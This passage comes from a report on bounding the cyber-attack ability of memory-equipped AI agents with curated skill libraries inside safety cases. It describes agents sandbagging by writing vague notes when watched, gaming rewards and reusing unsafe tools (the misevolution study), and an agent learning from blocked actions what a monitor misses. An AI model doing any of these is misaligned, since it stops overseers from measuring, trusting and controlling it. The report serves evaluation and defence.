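The costs in the table are based on AISI's figure of about $10 for an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. Each of the agent's own runs has 300 practice tasks and 200 test trials, so it costs about $5,000. AISI's figure comes from models released up to November 2025, and its most expensive attempts cost nearly $60, so the actual cost could be quite different.

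At the same price, 1,700 trials of the findable library would cost $17,000, and 200 trials of each of the four other single-store arms would cost $8,000 in total. With 20 own runs, the whole ladder comes to about $125,000, excluding the experts' pay and the cost of building the networks. A large AI company could afford that, but 80% of it goes to the own runs, which are the only part that shows whether the library works as a bound.

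The evaluator could test each store that an agent built itself 30 times and continue only with those that score well, which would reduce the cost of 299 runs to around $1 million. The savings are limited because the evaluator can't tell how good a store is until an agent has worked through the 300 tasks needed to build it.

### From short runs to long deployments

The worked example covers 300 practice tasks, while an agent in daily use might do 3,000 tasks in six months. Giving 20 copies that much practice would cost about $600,000, not counting other testing costs, so evaluators will want to extrapolate from shorter runs.

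They can start by copying each store at several points and testing the copies. Suppose the median score is 23% after 30 tasks, 27% after 100 and 31% after 300, so that each roughly threefold increase in practice adds four points. If this trend continues and the best agent keeps its ten-point lead over the median, that agent will match the findable library's score after about 1,700 tasks. After 3,000 tasks it will score 49%, two points above the supposed ceiling. The library would then be a valid upper bound for the claim about 300 tasks but too low for a claim about six months.

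No one has established that learning from practice follows such a curve. The logarithmic pattern in the AI Security Institute's results concerns tokens spent within one attempt, and in some experiments with saved skills, the benefits levelled off early or the skills got worse. Even for single attempts, the institute lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question.

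Extrapolation is especially unreliable when success requires many steps. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A curve of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to that point, and extending it would have predicted none at any larger budget. Similarly, an agent that had learned 30 of the 32 steps would still score zero on completed attacks. Counting completed steps would show its progress much earlier.

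The evaluator can check the extrapolation by running a few copies for the full 3,000 tasks and predicting their final scores from the first 300 before looking at the rest. If the predictions fail, the developer can still limit the deployment to match the test by clearing each agent's store after 300 tasks.

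## What can the result support in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers update them from the start of a system's development until the system is retired. A developer who has run the curated test would include the result in the safety case alongside other evidence.

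*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence includes test results and other data. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers build to a specification, and their justification largely holds until the next design change. AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and its abilities also depend on the prompts and software around it. An agent's store of skills and memories makes safety harder still to justify, because the agent may edit the store after every task.

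### The argument written out

Goemans and colleagues show how to build an inability argument about hacking. They start from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into smaller claims that tests can settle. Each threat they consider combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the system helps someone without technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They use two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles as proxies for the real attack, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

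The argument also needs a claim that the testers elicited everything they needed to from the system. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways this claim could be false: the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have sandbagged. They assume, without offering evidence, that these cover all the important cases.

An agent that saves what it learns makes that assumption harder to defend, because even a thorough test of a new agent doesn't cover what it learns later. This gap might count as a lack of effort, since the testers could have installed a library of skills and memories, but ruling it out takes different evidence, so it deserves its own premise in the safety case.

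For the imagined agent of the earlier sections, the claim might be that "with this model and harness, and a store that the developer clears after 300 tasks, the agent will break into fewer than 50% of small company networks". A developer could use it to argue that the agent can't cause serious harm by itself, given these premises:

| Premise | Evidence for it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
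| Any serious harm the agent could cause by itself requires at least this much hacking ability | Research on threats, reviewed by outside experts | There is an easier route that the experts missed |
| An agent that fails on the practice networks would fail on real ones | Comparisons of the practice networks with real ones | The developer chose networks that the agent handles badly |
| The tested model did its best | A version that doesn't refuse, training on demonstrations, records of the runs | The model sandbagged and training didn't fix it |
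| The findable library is at least as good as almost any store the agent would build | Stores from the agent's own runs, none of which scored higher | A rare run finds a much better method |
| The true score with the library is below 50% | Enough trials on enough different networks | The measured score was low by chance |
| The deployment stays within the tested conditions | Software limits, version records, inspections of the store | Someone adds a tool or lets agents share files |

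The premise about the library seems the most likely to fail. Agents that could practise against a reliable check overtook expert-written skills in three sets of experiments on ordinary work. Ruling out even fairly rare exceptions to the premise takes dozens of expensive runs. The agent could also deliberately save vague notes in its own stores when it suspects that someone is watching, which would make the expert library look better in the comparison than it should. The sandbagging experiments described earlier concern answers, code and actions during a test, so they don't show whether models would sandbag in their notes, or whether anyone would notice.

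Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that later work could attach probabilities. Suppose the developer is 80% confident in the premise about the library and 95% confident in each of the other five, assuming in each case that the earlier premises hold. The chance that all six hold is

```
0.80 × 0.95^5 ≈ 0.62
```

Raising the 80% premise to 95% would increase the total to about 74%, whereas raising one of the other premises from 95% to 99% would increase it only to about 64%, so with these numbers the developer should spend any additional money on more of the agent's own runs. The 62% understates how safe the agent is, though, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, the agent might build a store slightly better than the library and still score below 50%.

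### Can a test ever bound the worst case?

A sceptic can reject the whole argument on principle. The researchers who met in Singapore in 2026 agreed that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. If they are right, a low score never justifies saying that an agent can't do something.

The claim in the safety case covers only the stores that one agent will build in a fixed deployment, within a fixed budget, and not the best library that anyone could write. The evaluator can sample those stores by letting copies of the agent work. Sampling helps estimate how often an agent's own store will beat the red team's library, which a search for the worst case doesn't. A sample can still miss such a store, so the developer has to leave a margin and state how much risk remains.

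Goemans and colleagues also rely on safety margins. They acknowledge that some attackers will keep better methods to themselves, and that a nation state may have a private collection of software weaknesses for training a model. They respond by setting the danger threshold low enough that the system would still be harmless if somebody got more out of it than the testers did. This protects against moderate improvements, but a margin of ten points would be too small if one good idea could take an agent from 30% to 90%.

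The sceptic has the better argument when the developer can't keep the deployment fixed. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can install any store, and nobody can force them to clear it after 300 tasks. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take such a system offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. If the agent runs on the developer's own servers and the developer controls its store, a test calibrated on the dangerous task or a close stand-in can support the narrower claim.

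### What rules and company policies require

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, has a safety and security chapter for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission planned to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

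According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that reduce the risks of getting too little out of the model and of being deceived by it. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects it to be used. Examples include adjusting the computing power used during a test, rate limits, the harness and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

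Memory and skill libraries aren't among these examples, but the two things developers have to match correspond closely to the misuse library and the self-teaching library. If a company sells an agent with memory switched on but tests it only with an empty store, the test doesn't seem to match the expected use. If evaluators show that curated stores work, the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods could also come to include them without any change to the Code.

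The chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, although it includes a principle that developers should assess risks in context. This may leave a gap, because the agent's store of skills and memories is part of the system. One company may train the model while another builds the harness, decides what the agent can save, and knows how long it will run. In that case, only the second company can limit the real store, though the model's developer can still test a likely one.

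The Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with this standard. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both give the model more chances within a test, but neither lets it benefit from earlier work.

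Anthropic's policy has changed a lot since then. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, and committed Anthropic to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on regular risk reports and on external reviews of them. A curated score would fit well in such a report, and reviewers could ask how the red team had calibrated it.

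*Safety security framework*, METR's example of a company policy based on the EU Code, has headings for safety margins and for reassessment after material changes. A company adapting it could count a certain amount of growth in an agent's store of skills and memories as a material change. Otherwise, the agent could change substantially while its model and version number stayed the same.

### How much can rest on limited ability?

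The case that AI models pose a low risk can rest mainly on an inability argument, which says that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

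The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, if limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model is safe, anything that adds ability after the assessment, including a growing store of skills and memories, weakens that conclusion.

The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, calls this the most important claim because several others depend on it. Anthropic has found no sign of some kinds of misalignment, but this is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden them. The report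 lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

An agent could get better at evading a monitor through experience. If it saved a note each time the monitor blocked an action, it might eventually learn what the monitor misses. A red team could test this in advance by writing those notes itself and measuring how often the agent then gets past the monitor. The red team would have to base the notes on feedback the agent would see, since the agent can't record that a monitor flagged it if it never finds out. The test would provide direct evidence about the claim that much of Anthropic's argument depends on.

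Any such test also needs hard enough tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to provide a bound by testing alone. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. If an agent already passes nearly every task with an empty store, testing it with a library can't show the limit of its abilities, so the evaluator has to build harder tasks before asking experts to write skills.

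Developers without a hard enough test have turned to weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. Anthropic's evaluations were saturated, so it judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR had much more access, including extensive unpublished data, when it reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a model may be that close to a threshold, a developer has little room for error in estimating what the model's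 store of skills and memories could add.

### What to do with each result

Suppose the findable library scores 47% in enough trials to put the upper limit below 50%, and none of the agent's own runs beats it. The developer can then use the argument above and deploy the agent under the tested conditions, stating the chance that a rare store would exceed the bound.

If nobody has compared the library with stores that the agent built, the same 47% is still worth reporting, but not as an upper bound. The developer could run that comparison, switch off the agent's ability to save skills, or keep the agent in use for only a very short time.

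A high score can also come from knowledge that the experts supplied, as when the full library scores 58% and the findable version 47%. The developer then needs safeguards against misuse, such as limits on who can use the agent for security work. It should also keep the supplied knowledge away from the agent by checking which documents and websites the agent can reach. If somebody publishes the method, the developer should repeat the test. Anyone who steals the red team's library can install it, so the developer should protect it as carefully as a working attack tool.

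If the agent scores 55% with only the findable library, the inability argument fails for this deployment. The agent may not reach 55% by itself, because experts still chose and arranged the material, but the developer has no good grounds for saying it won't. Goemans and colleagues mention that a developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the system if it tried to cause harm, or that the system can be trusted not to try. Both arguments need evidence that a curated capability test doesn't provide. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment suggest that the argument from trust is especially hard to make now.

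The developer could also change the deployment and test again. It could reduce the budget, remove the pass-or-fail signal that lets the agent tell which attacks work, or let the agent store facts about its users but no scripts. Each change makes the agent less useful. The developer also has to write a new findable library each time, because the agent may no longer be able to find some of the old items under the new conditions.

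### Keeping the claim true after release

The simplest way to keep an agent within a tested budget is to limit its store of skills and memories. The developer can cap the store's size, clear it after a set number of tasks, and stop the agent from importing skills that other agents or strangers wrote. The harness has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt may not be enough.

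*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides some evidence for this. The researchers studied agents that expand their own memories and sets of tools, and looked for "misevolution". For example, an agent might adopt an unsafe shortcut from its memories, or create a harmful tool and then use it. Safety reminders and restrictions in the prompt gave only superficial protection. Agents still gamed their rewards and reused unsafe tools at rates the researchers considered non-negligible. In a separate experiment, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to become less safe.

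These experiments measure how safely agents behave as they accumulate memories and tools, so they can't establish an upper limit on what the agents could do. An agent could stay well below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability while its memories lead it to take shortcuts in ordinary work. A developer who wants the safety case to cover both capability and behavior needs to run both kinds of test.

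Inspecting the store can show the developer that the safety case is wrong. The red team's library serves as a list of what the experts thought the agent might learn. If an inspector finds a working attack technique that isn't on the list, the premise about the library is in doubt, and the red team should add the technique and test again. Reading alone could miss a lot, because notes that look harmless one at a time may be more powerful together. An agent's notes may also be stored on a customer's computer, where the developer has no right to read them.

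Where the developer does have access, it can copy a working agent's store, install the copy in a sealed network and run the hacking test. This measures what that agent can do now, so the developer doesn't have to guess what it would have written. The curated bound then has to cover only the period until the next test. A developer with thousands of agents could test a random sample of stores plus those that have grown most.

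A new model or harness also needs a new test, but Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. A company running an agent on such a model should fix the model version where it can, and otherwise treat the safety case as suspended until it has tested the new model.

Goemans and colleagues want a developer to decide in advance how it will revise the safety case when circumstances change and how it will take the system offline in an emergency. They also warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. If the agents have a store, the developer can return every agent to an empty one instead of shutting down, provided that it has tested that starting state with the current model and harness. This less drastic step removes what the agents have saved but leaves the service running.
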